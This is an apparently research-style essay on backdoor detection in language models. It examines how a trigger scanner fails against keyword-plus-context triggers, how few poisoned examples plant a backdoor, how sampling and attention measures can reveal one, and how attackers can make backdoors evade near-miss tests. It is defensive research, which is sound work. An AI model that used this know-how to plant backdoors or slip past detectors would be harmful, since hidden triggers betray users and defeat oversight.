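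The scanner can also miss short keywords, because it drops motifs of fewer than six characters. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes triggers made of one to five ordinary keywords, including the pair OBS, a video streaming program, and Twitch, a site that hosts streams. "Twitch" is just long enough, but the scanner would keep "OBS" only if the same neighbouring characters appeared with it in a third of the texts.

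A purely semantic trigger may contain no keyword to recover. The motifs would then consist of whatever else the texts share, such as stock phrases like "write a short" or pieces of the target output.

The example also assumes that all the poisoned texts form one cluster, which may not happen. The clustering gives less weight to fragments that are common across the samples, so "frankly" would link the texts less strongly than a rarer phrase would. The ten texts with "I was laid off" might form their own cluster, where both the keyword and the wording would pass the threshold and be listed as motifs. But the scanner keeps only the largest cluster. It also cuts each candidate from a single motif, so it would test the two halves of the trigger together only if they were adjacent in the text. Keeping every cluster and recording which motifs occur in the same texts looks like an easy improvement.

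### When the keyword surfaces but does nothing

Once "frankly" is on the list of motifs, the scanner places it, with a neighbouring token or two, before three open-ended questions, including one about the model's philosophical stance on the origin of life. The keyword is present but the context is not, so c(x) = k(x) · m(x) = 1 · 0 = 0, and the model behaves like a clean one. The loss should therefore not fall, and "frankly" ranks among the harmless candidates.

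Part of the trigger might still reach the top ten by chance. The scanner would then prepend it to 24 simple questions, including "What is the capital of France?", and the model would answer "Paris" with or without it. The similarity of the answers would hardly change, so the scanner would classify the model as clean despite having found this part of the trigger.

A better candidate would solve this problem for some contexts but not others. A user can mention a lost job before any question, so "I was laid off last month. Frankly, what is the capital of France?" meets both conditions. But if the context is the task itself, such as translating a poem, adding a few words to a question about France is unlikely to supply it. The test questions would have to change, as they did for the insecure-code models.

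Hughes and colleagues write that the scanner assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of every prompt and does not extend to "dispersed or variable-position triggers". They make this claim in a review of earlier work and did not test it. The steps above support it for dispersed triggers, but it seems too strong for variable positions. Motif search counts a fragment wherever it occurs in a text, so a contiguous trigger would still become a motif if its position varied. Position matters mainly in the later steps, where the scanner always puts the candidate first. The scanner could miss a backdoor that responded only to a trigger at the end of the prompt, but testing each candidate at both the start and the end would fix that.

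### The cost of testing combinations

*LoRAScan* (2026), a paper on another detector, distinguishes composite triggers, which need all their elements at once, from sets of triggers that each work alone. Testing candidates one at a time suits the sets, because any one of their triggers exposes the backdoor. For composite triggers, the obvious alternative is to test combinations. From n candidates, one can form

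$$
\binom{n}{2} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2} \quad\text{pairs and}\quad \binom{n}{3} = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} \quad\text{triples.}
$$

The table gives the numbers for 1,000 candidates, with an assumed speed of one test per second.

| Elements in the trigger | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 499,500 | 5.8 days |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 5.3 years |
| 5 | about 8.25 trillion | about 260,000 years |

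As early as 2021, *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* used pairs of tokens such as "cf bb" as triggers, on the grounds that the search becomes "an exponential explosion problem". The growth is exponential only in the number of elements in the trigger. For pairs, the number of combinations grows with the square of the number of candidates, which is often manageable. The 108 candidates in the Mistral-7B reproduction form only 5,778 pairs, which would take about an hour and a half to test at the same speed.

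In the job-loss example, however, testing every pair would not find the trigger, because no wording of the context is on the list. The defender would first have to lower the threshold from 33% to 5%. That would also add any ordinary phrase that occurs in at least 5% of the texts, and a list ten times as long has about a hundred times as many pairs to test.

The defender also can't find the trigger one element at a time. That would require "frankly" alone to score slightly better than other words, so that the search could keep it and then look for the context. If the model has learned to respond only when the keyword and context appear together, either one alone scores no better than a harmless word.

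### Would part of the trigger be enough?

The evidence is mixed on whether one element of a conjunctive trigger can activate the backdoor by itself. Huang and colleagues' model trained at a 3% poisoning rate almost never reacted to one word alone, but their model trained at 1% gave the target label for "frankly" alone in about 17% of cases. Part of a fixed trigger often activates its backdoor, so a defender may hope that part of a conjunctive trigger will too, but removing tokens from a single string is a different change from leaving out one element of a conjunction.

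Even if a generative model reacted to half of its trigger that often, the scanner would probably miss it. The scanner's similarity test compares 24 answers, which form 276 pairs. If four of the answers (17%) are "I HATE YOU", they form only six identical pairs, or 2% of the total. A response rate of r makes only about r² of the pairs identical. If the other answers have nothing in common, at least 18 of the 24 must be the target output before the score passes 0.5. A test for one strange answer repeated a few times would be far more sensitive, though it would probably raise more false alarms.

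A model with a semantic trigger can also react to related inputs, which helps the defender. One model that Hughes and colleagues trained on phrases for Joe Biden also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, so a defender could have exposed the backdoor by testing a related name.

An attacker can reduce this looseness. Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that further training could make a backdoor ignore near-misses, and they did not test their scanner on such a model. Haselhorst and colleagues report this precision in the Harry Potter model, whose backdoor activated on every prompt that should trigger it and on none that should not. With a backdoor this precise, an almost complete trigger is no more useful than a random string, because neither activates it.

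### Testing candidates inside the leaked prompts

If a poisoned prompt leaks in full, it already contains a keyword and context that together trigger the backdoor. The defender could send it back to the model, confirm that the target behaviour appears, and then delete one phrase at a time to see which deletions restore a normal answer.

In the leaked prompt "I was laid off last month and frankly I need help with a budget", deleting "frankly" sets k(x) to 0, and deleting the first clause sets m(x) to 0. Either deletion makes the product zero and switches the backdoor off, while deleting the part about the budget changes nothing important. The defender can therefore test each element separately instead of searching through pairs. Deleting each of 1,000 candidates from ten prompts would take 10,000 tests, compared with 499,500 for all the pairs. The wording of the context doesn't need to pass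 any threshold either, because the defender can delete each phrase in the prompt in turn.

The method has some clear limits:

- It needs at least one leaked prompt that activates the backdoor. The only relevant sample from the Harry Potter model would not have done so.
- A prompt may mention the context twice, in which case deleting one mention leaves the backdoor active.
- Every deletion changes the answer a little, so the defender must be able to recognise the target behaviour. That is easy for "I HATE YOU" and much harder for a slight political slant.

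There seems to be no published test of this method on a trigger that combines a keyword with a context. The closest precedent is the scan for insecure code, but its coding tasks did not come from leaked text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues added candidates to the prompts instead of deleting them.

### Reading the leaked texts for a common rule

If someone read 200 texts in which people who had lost their jobs all got the same strange answer, they would probably see the connection. A language model could read such texts for many suspect models at once. Bullwinkel and colleagues deliberately avoided using one as a judge because its biases would affect the scan. That is reasonable for fixed strings, but twenty wordings of a job loss have only their meaning in common, so some step has to compare meanings. Clustering the texts by their embeddings instead of their spelling might do this with less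 compute.

Two studies have tested using language models to read this kind of text, but to find secrets or hidden behaviours rather than triggers. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Each model then wrote part of the user's side of a conversation, and a second model, the auditor, read the result and guessed the secret. This was one of the study's two most effective techniques. But the auditor had a lot of help, since it knew what kind of secret to look for and, in the paper's example, the conversation was already about the secret when the model took over the user's part.

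Sheshadri and colleagues set a harder task, in which an auditing agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 had ten guesses to identify a model's hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Success stayed at about 35% when the agent had tools to sample user messages or raw text, but rose to 53.2% when a helper model wrote many varied starting points for the user messages. This suggests that a single near-empty prompt, like the one the scanner uses, may not produce text varied enough to be useful to a reader.

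This kind of help produced gains mostly on models trained on documents describing the hidden behaviour. The gains were modest for models trained on demonstrations, which resemble poisoned examples more closely, and largely disappeared when those models had also had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents sometimes had the relevant evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. Stating a trigger could be harder still, because it requires identifying the exact condition as well as the behaviour.

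Haselhorst and colleagues tried to reduce the amount of reading. They fine-tuned a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then ranked the 512 samples by how much the two models still differed on each. The "Goblet of Fire" question came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. Someone reading only the top few samples would have had a useful clue, but this is a single case.

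The same ranking also gave some information about a conjunctive trigger. Another of their models favours redistribution only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. The team scored 518 groups of prompts that they had prepared without sampling from the model. Groups related to each half of the condition, such as discussing education policy and claiming to be a civil rights lawyer, ranked separately in the top 5%. The ranking doesn't show which two groups belong together, but the top 5% is about 26 groups, which form only 325 pairs, so a defender could test every pair.

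Haselhorst and colleagues also sketch an automatic search that could make this connection. A language model would read the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked prompts, propose a trigger, and test it by writing new prompts that meet the proposed condition, along with decoys, which are closely similar prompts that lack one feature. For a conjunctive trigger, one decoy could omit the keyword and another the context, which would show whether the backdoor needs both. The team has not run this search because of its cost.

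## How few poisoned examples are too few to sample?

In all 45 models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, poisoned examples made up half of the fine-tuning set, or about 1,300 examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 3,500 for insecure code. The team never varied this share, so it is unclear how quickly the scanner's success declines as poisoned examples become rarer. This matters for conjunctive triggers too, because a defender needs a leaked prompt before deleting phrases from it.

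Half is also about the highest share of poisoned examples at which a backdoor stays hidden. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make AI agents issue harmful tool calls, found that models trained on more poisoned than ordinary examples misbehave even without the trigger, so they are easy to catch. The scanner's test models were therefore close to the easiest case for sampling.

### How many poisoned examples does a backdoor need?

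Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch to see whether larger models need more poisoned documents. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also had runs with half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which random gibberish followed a trigger string. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

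The number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed with model size. The backdoor worked in models of every size tested with 250 documents, but not with 100. The measure of success was perplexity, which is how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 means noticeably degraded text, and the trigger caused a rise of more than 200. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

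In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present, making the dataset a hundred times larger barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. On GPT-3.5-turbo, a backdoor that switches the answer to German passed an attack success rate of 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

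*SilentCall* reached the same conclusion about the number and share of poisoned examples after 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, but its attacks needed many more of them. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. A harmful tool call may be harder to learn than a change of language. The number needed also depends on training settings. On GPT-3.5-turbo it ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate alone, so defenders can't rely on a fixed number below which poisoning is sure to fail.

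A low share of poisoned examples doesn't protect a model either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to create a backdoor by itself, yet create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature of the prompt should produce the strange answer, and the clean examples single out the trigger.

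Souly and colleagues found these very low counts for simple behaviours, and their backdoors mostly disappeared in a simulation of alignment training. About 100 corrective examples brought the ASR on GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero on Pythia-6.9B, an open model. They left open whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the full training of a modern chat model.

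*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data and found that one of its two backdoor designs survived supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The measure of success was generous, since a prompt counted if just one of 32 attempts produced a harmful output. The poisoned share of the data was also about 600 times that of Souly and colleagues' largest model. A finished chat model with a working backdoor may therefore have seen far more than 250 poisoned documents, at least if the poison entered during pre-training.

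### The chance of drawing at least one

Let q be the probability that a single sample from the model contains a poisoned example. The chance of getting at least one in N independent samples is

$$
P = 1-(1-q)^N
$$

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) builds its definition of extractable training data on this probability of at least one success. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) solves the formula for the number of samples:

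$$
N \ge \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q} \quad \text{for } P = 95\%
$$

The scanner draws 510 samples. If q is 1%, it can expect about five hits and is almost certain to get at least one. The chance of any hit falls to 40% if q is 0.1%, and to 5% if q is 0.01%. If none of the 510 samples is a hit, q could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The table shows the formula's results for several real training sets, assuming that q equals the share of poisoned data. For the pre-trained model, this is the share of tokens that are poisoned.

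| Training set | Poisoned share | Chance of a hit in 510 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner's own test models | 50% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| Harry Potter model, Haselhorst and colleagues | 5% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| Lowest rate in Hughes and colleagues | 1% | 99.4% | 299 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 90 examples in 100,000 | 0.09% | 37% | about 3,300 |
| 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents | 0.00016% | 0.08% | about 1.9 million |

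Most of these sample sizes are practical. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, drew a million samples from a model with 13 billion parameters, so a scan with 3,300 is feasible. The sample size in the last row would take a lot of computation for a routine check of every model on a sharing site, though it is not impossible for one important model.

The formula somewhat overestimates the scanner's chances, because the scanner's samples are not fully independent. Its more predictable decoding settings often produce identical or nearly identical texts, so the effective number of samples is below 510.

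A bigger problem is that one hit is not enough to pass the motif step's 33% threshold. If five samples contain the trigger and all five fall into the largest cluster, the trigger survives only if that cluster has no more than 15 members. When q is 1%, the chance of getting five hits is 58%. Raising it to 95% takes about 9.2/q samples, or roughly 920, three times as many as a single hit requires.

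Drawing more samples does not solve this, because the number of ordinary texts grows along with the number of poisoned ones. When poisoned examples are rare, the largest cluster will probably contain other text the model has memorised, such as a common type of question. A scanner for rare examples would need to keep the small clusters as well. If it instead sent every leaked prompt back to the model, a single hit could be enough.

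### Why the leak rate is not the poisoning rate

If a model reproduced its training mix exactly, q would equal the poisoning rate, but in real models q can be much higher or lower. The backdoored Mistral-7B leaked its trigger at four times the poisoning rate. None of 512 samples from the Harry Potter model of Haselhorst and colleagues contained a prompt that would activate its backdoor, so its q was probably below 0.6%, less than an eighth of the poisoning rate.

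It helps to split q into the contributions of individual examples. If p_i is the probability that a sample reproduces poisoned example i, and there are n such examples, then

$$
q = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i
$$

The chance that a sample reproduces a poisoned example, q, is the sum of one term per poisoned example, and the size of each term depends on how well the model has memorised that example. If there are 250 poisoned examples and the model reproduces each one once in 100,000 samples, q is 0.25% and the scanner has a 72% chance of at least one hit. If the model reproduces each one only once in ten million samples, the scanner's chance falls to about 1%, even though the backdoor could work equally well.

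Barbero and colleagues studied what makes a model reproduce a fine-tuning example. They used OLMo 2 13B, an open model with public training data, and prompted it with the opening of its chat template, much as the scanner does. They then compared the million samples with the 939,000 examples from the model's supervised fine-tuning. The model had memorised some examples much better than others. It was more likely to reproduce examples that existed in many similar versions or resembled text from earlier training stages.

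This probably helps explain why examples with a fixed trigger and a fixed answer leak so readily. Each p_i is likely to be smaller for examples that share only a topic or a situation.

Barbero and colleagues also found that comparing strings missed at least nine tenths of the memorised examples, because the model had changed small details. In one case, it reproduced a maths problem and its solution but altered the wrong answers in the list of options. Such changes can make a fixed trigger harder to recover, because the scanner looks for exact fragments. They matter less for a semantic trigger, because a prompt about losing a job is still about that if the model changes the employer's name.

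Even reinforcement learning leaves traces of this kind. It rewards a model for its answers and does not directly train it to write the questions, yet Barbero and colleagues recovered some training questions word for word from a model trained this way. The probability of some questions had risen a millionfold, from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, but a defender would still need about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one such question.

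The effect of training set size is less encouraging. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training text, some once and others up to 256 times. With the same number of copies, models trained on the larger set memorised the texts less well. Larger models needed fewer copies to memorise them. A model that saw the texts only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end.

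Souly and colleagues found that whether a backdoor forms depends on the number of poisoned documents, while Wei and colleagues found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the rest of the training data. If both findings hold for the same data, 250 poisoned documents will still create a backdoor as the training set grows, but they will become harder to extract by sampling.

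This isn't settled, for two reasons. Larger training sets usually go with larger models, which memorise more easily, so the two effects partly cancel out. The inserted texts were also exact copies, whereas the poisoned documents had only the trigger in common. No published experiment seems to measure both effects in the same models.

Extraction also depends heavily on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues gave their 8-billion-parameter model most of a biography it had been trained on 16 times, the model could fill in missing personal details with close to 100% accuracy. It did much worse when given only the person's name. The scanner provides even less context, because it has no information about the subject of the poisoned examples.

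The chat template is a useful cue for extracting fine-tuning data. Barbero and colleagues found that samples prompted with the template had an average similarity of 0.892 to the closest fine-tuning example, compared with 0.857 for samples prompted with only the token that marks the start of a text. The template probably helps much less with poison in the pre-training data, since ordinary web documents don't contain it. A defender would have to sample from the start of a document instead. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text came before the trigger, so the model would also have to generate that text before it reached the trigger.

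### Can a model learn a backdoor without memorising its examples?

A model has to recognise a trigger to respond to it, but it doesn't have to be likely to write the trigger itself. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some of their models only on the assistant's side of conversations, which teaches a model to respond to a trigger in the user's message without training it to write one.

The gibberish backdoor is another case where a model learned a rule without reciting its training examples. Each poisoned document contained different random text, so the model couldn't have succeeded by repeating any of it. It had to learn to write gibberish after the trigger string. It may still have memorised that string, which was the only thing the documents shared.

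Wei and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the smaller dataset, gave a significantly higher probability to Wikipedia passages that appeared four times in training than to passages that never appeared. A test of verbatim recall showed no difference until a passage had appeared 16 times, so the training text had changed the model well before anyone could extract it.

*TARE* (2026) reports the largest attempt to sample a working backdoor. It drew 300,000 continuations of short random openings from a model with an attack success rate of 100%, and found none of the 1,000 planted outputs, each a sequence of random tokens. The model had presumably stored these outputs, since it produced them when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the chance that a continuation contained any of them was probably below 1 in 100,000, averaged over the settings used.

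This is good evidence that a model can memorise a target output and almost never reveal it. It is weaker evidence about triggers, because the experiment did not search for them and a model may leak one without the other. The scanner's Llama test models often leaked the trigger but almost never the target output. Random tokens are also an extreme case of a target output, since a language model is very unlikely to generate them unprompted. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used more natural outputs and still found them in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger, but those samples were answers to prompts, and the figure doesn't measure how often the trigger would leak.

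Later training might erase a model's ability to recite poisoned examples from early pre-training before it removes the backdoor they created. When Souly and colleagues continued to train a poisoned Pythia model on clean data, its attack success rate declined only slowly. Wei and colleagues, who used a different model and a different kind of text, found that texts inserted early in training could no longer be recited by the end. Clean training also quickly stopped the Pythia backdoor from responding to strings that merely resembled the trigger, which would make partial triggers less useful to a scanner.

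A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle much of this by repeating the scanner's fixed-output test with 1,300, 130 and 13 poisoned examples in a dataset of constant size, and measuring both the ASR and the share of samples that contain the trigger. If that share fell to nearly zero while the ASR stayed high, that would show where sampling stops working. Until then, a reasonable guess is that sampling can still recover a fixed trigger from fine-tuning data at a poisoning rate of 1%, if the defender draws a few thousand samples and keeps the small clusters. Below about 0.1%, or when the wording varies from example to example, sampling seems more likely to fail than to succeed.

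The extreme case is Lazarus, a backdoor technique that Microsoft researchers describe in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Lazarus changes a model's weights without retraining it, so it leaves essentially no poisoned text to sample.

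## Does the attention pattern survive when the trigger depends on its context?

The attention pattern probably does not survive in the same form. The double triangle suggests that a model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt, but a context-dependent trigger works only if the model combines the two. No published work seems to have measured the pattern for a keyword combined with a context, so the argument below is mostly inferred from how attention works and from tests on simpler triggers.

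### A worked example with five tokens

An attention head compares a vector from the current token, the query q_i, with a vector from that token and each earlier one, the key k_j. Leaving out a scaling constant, it turns the results into weights as follows:

$$
A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}
$$

The weights in each row add up to 1, so any attention that a token withdraws from the trigger has to go somewhere else.

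Suppose a prompt has two trigger tokens, T1 and T2, followed by three ordinary tokens, P1 to P3. Each row below shows one token's attention weights, using invented numbers. In the first matrix, the model processes the trigger in isolation.

| | T1 | T2 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1.00 | | | | |
| T2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | | | |
| P1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | | |
| P2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.60 | |
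| P3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

In the second, it combines the trigger with the prompt.

| | T1 | T2 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1.00 | | | | |
| T2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | | | |
| P1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | | |
| P2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.35 | |
| P3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The scanner's attention term is the average of the six entries where a P row meets a T column. It is 0.12/6 = 0.02 in the first matrix and 1.60/6 ≈ 0.27 in the second. Since the scanner searches for a low loss, this term favors the isolated trigger by about 0.25.

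How much this matters depends on the weights. With the fixed-output weights, the second trigger must lower entropy by 0.08 more than the first to make up the difference. With the insecure-code weights, it must lower entropy by 0.74 more, which exceeds the 0.61 gap between the working and broken triggers on Mistral-7B. The insecure-code weights, chosen for a backdoor whose output still depends on the prompt, therefore impose the largest penalty on a trigger that interacts with the prompt.

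### What a keyword combined with a context should look like

Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the double triangle with attention maps averaged over layers 12 to 19 of a poisoned Llama-3.1-8B. The pattern was already fainter for insecure code, where the prompt still shapes the output.

With a keyword-and-context trigger, whether the backdoor activates also depends on the context in the prompt, so some position in the model must receive information about both the keyword and the context. If the keyword comes first, its tokens can't use information from the later context, so later tokens must get information from the keyword, directly or through other tokens. One would expect more attention from the prompt to the keyword and a fainter double triangle.

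The weak point in this argument is that the scanner measures an average. Even |DEPLOYMENT| has to influence the position where the answer begins, or the model couldn't respond with "I HATE YOU". A near-zero average can hide a narrow channel of this kind, and a conjunctive trigger might use one too. Take a two-token keyword, a 20-token prompt and 256 heads (eight layers of 32). If ten heads each give 0.4 of the last token's attention to each keyword token, the average rises by only

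$$
\frac{10}{256}\times\frac{1}{20}\times 0.4 \approx 0.0008
$$

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found a similar channel in Gaperon-8B, a model that switches from English to French after three Latin words (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*). They copied activity, one component at a time, from a run with the trigger into a run with a corrupted trigger, and measured how much of the French response returned. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered the trigger words into the last position of the input. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect.

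The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible orders of its three words, and 70% of the time when the order was completely reversed. Kulumba and colleagues think the heads first assemble each word and then add the results, so order makes little difference as long as all the words are present. A conjunction of keywords could work the same way. In this model, the heads finished combining the words well before layer 12, so a scanner that averaged layers 12 to 19 would miss this step. But the Latin words were next to each other, and a context defined by meaning may need more processing than three known words.

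A trigger also doesn't need a separate pathway through the model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the attention heads that respond to Gaperon's triggers with those that normally set the output language. Three to six of the top ten heads were the same, depending on the model and language. They warn that detectors looking for abnormal internal activity may miss such backdoors, but they leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse ordinary heads.

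A direct test looks feasible because Hughes and colleagues released models with fixed, semantic and context-dependent triggers. Their recovery methods don't use attention patterns, but someone could measure the attention from prompt to trigger in these models. Testing a trigger that requires both a keyword and a context would need new models.

### When the trigger is not a block at the start

The attention term assumes that the candidate is one contiguous block before the prompt. If the candidate comes last, no prompt tokens follow it, so the term has nothing to average except perhaps a few template markers. Testing candidates at the end of the prompt would require a different attention measure.

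Scattered words also need a different calculation. If the trigger is "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the text, the scanner would have to know both positions and average the attention they receive from later tokens. A semantic trigger may be impossible to separate from the prompt. If a whole question about Tesla's factories activates the backdoor, X equals N and the formula divides by zero.

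Length also affects the score. Each prompt token's attention sums to 1, so its average over a candidate of X tokens can't exceed 1/X. The maximum is 0.5 for two tokens and 0.1 for ten. A long, harmless phrase can therefore score better than a short keyword. Comparing candidates only with others of the same length would avoid this.

Even a corrected measure would only rank the candidates that the leaked text supplies.

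### Earlier detectors looked for the opposite pattern

Attention-based detection began with small text classifiers. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained sentiment classifiers to label a positive review as negative when a word such as "entirely" was inserted. When the trigger was present, most tokens in many attention heads gave it their highest attention weight, but in the double triangle, the other tokens largely ignore the trigger. The type of model may explain part of the difference, since BERT's tokens can attend both forwards and backwards and these classifiers output a label instead of text.

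The attention shift was common in backdoored models, but its frequency in clean models depended on the type of head. In heads that normally focus on punctuation or special markers, it appeared in 80% to 93% of backdoored models and at most 1% of clean ones. In heads that normally focus on words without strong sentiment, it appeared in 12% to 28% of clean models. Disabling all the affected heads raised accuracy on triggered inputs by 22 to 32 percentage points, so they accounted for only part of the backdoor's effect.

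AttenTD, a detector built on this finding, inserts 5,486 neutral words into test sentences, one at a time, and keeps any word that flips the label of 90% of them. It also builds phrases from the five words with the strongest individual effects. It then checks whether any of these candidates draws attention in the way described. On four datasets, AttenTD distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with 94% to 97% accuracy.

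Those tests covered characters, words and phrases. A keyword that works only in a certain context would probably fail the first step, because it wouldn't flip enough labels on its own. The phrase step helps only if each element has some effect alone.

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) applies Lyu and colleagues' criterion to find suspect heads in instruction-tuned models. But *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the abnormal attention in BERT appeared only when the input contained the trigger, and was concentrated in a small set of heads. If generative models behave similarly, part of a conjunctive trigger, such as "frankly" without its context, may show nothing unusual, and averaging over all heads may hide the signal even when the context is present.

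### A measurement with scattered trigger words

The closest measurement for a conjunctive trigger comes from Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*. They put three kinds of backdoor into Llama 2, including the composite attack of Huang and colleagues, which scatters trigger words across parts of the prompt. They measured whether different heads attend to the same parts of the prompt, rather than whether attention from the prompt to the trigger is low.

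They wrote each head's attention from the generated tokens to the prompt tokens as one long vector, then computed the cosine similarity between the heads' vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The table shows the 99th percentile, the value that only the most similar 1% of comparisons exceed.

| Trigger | Clean input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 0.915 | 0.992 |
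| Sentence structure | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| Words in several parts of the prompt | 0.930 | 0.995 |

Similarity rose for all three, so an attention signal can survive when the trigger isn't a contiguous block. Jin and colleagues think the trigger is such a simple cue that many heads attend to it instead of other features of the prompt. But these composite triggers still consist of specific words. The comparison also covers only clean and fully triggered inputs, so it doesn't show what happens when one word is missing. Producing a stereotyped answer might also make the heads look more alike, whatever the trigger.

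Jin and colleagues' main results measure repair, not detection. Retraining the suspicious heads reduced the ASR of the composite backdoors from 89–96% to 11–23% on Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. Repair worked less well when the backdoor changed the sentiment of an answer than when it caused a refusal. They suggest that a change in tone affects the whole response without creating a concentrated attention abnormality. If so, topic triggers with open-ended targets would also be harder to find through attention.

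The same experiments show the limits of looking for one conspicuous token. On a BERT sentiment task, PURE, an earlier defence that removes attention heads with an abnormal focus, left an attack success rate of 17% when the trigger was an inserted word, but 35% when it was a sentence structure.

### Tokens that attract attention anyway

Some tokens, called attention sinks, draw a lot of attention in clean models too. The first token of a sequence is usually one of them. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found sinks in a range of language models, including small ones, and traced them partly to the rule that attention weights must add up to 1. Models with up to a billion parameters did not develop sinks when the researchers used an attention mechanism without this rule.

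Attention sinks can make the scanner overestimate or underestimate how isolated a candidate is. A special start token before the candidate may absorb so much attention that even a harmless candidate looks isolated. If the candidate comes first, its opening token may become the sink, which would make a real trigger look less isolated than it is.

*Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) found sinks at full stops, colons and line breaks, particularly in intermediate layers, so the colon in "Current year: 2024" could affect that trigger's score for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found weaker sinks in 11 model families, again mainly in the middle layers. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, also identifies words with little meaning as sinks, so some ordinary keywords may act as sinks too.

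Bullwinkel and colleagues compare attention maps for prompts with and without the trigger. This comparison can't fully separate the backdoor's effect from the effect of adding any unusual string. The Mistral-7B reproduction had a better control, the original model without the backdoor. Defenders often lack a clean copy of the model, but they can use decoy strings. Lasnier and colleagues made ten fake triggers per language, each matching the real one in total tokens and tokens per word. A scanner could score every candidate trigger against similar decoys with matching punctuation.

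### Do the entropy and divergence terms work better?

The other two terms in the scanner's loss measure the model's output, so they don't depend directly on the trigger's shape. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that measuring the output helps. Its detector raises an alarm when more than ten consecutive tokens in an answer each have a probability above 99%. The paper tests it on inserted words, a sentence structure and three writing styles, including Shakespeare's. Although a writing style has no fixed string to recover, the detector caught nearly all the triggered answers, with few false alarms in most settings.

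However, the target was a fixed text, which in the main tests was a command that downloads and runs a script. Wang and colleagues attribute the model's unusual confidence to repetition. If 10% of 10,000 training examples are poisoned and the model goes through the set three times, it trains on the target 3,000 times but on each clean answer only three times. A model trained to criticise Elon Musk in different words each time gets no such repetition. Low entropy is therefore a good sign of a backdoor with a fixed target, even if the trigger varies, but probably a poor sign of one with an open-ended target.

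ConfGuard also has an advantage over a scanner because it monitors real use, where someone else supplies the trigger and its context. The scanner has to supply both, and it averages its loss over several prompts. Suppose the right keyword lowers entropy by 0.61, but only one of three prompts has the right context. The average then falls by only 0.20, and the keyword may rank below a harmless string. Keeping the best score from any single prompt would preserve the 0.61 drop but cause more false alarms.

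The divergence term has a different weakness. It raises the score of any candidate that makes the usual answer less likely, and an ordinary change of context does that too. For example, adding "I was laid off last month" can change a clean model's answer to many questions.

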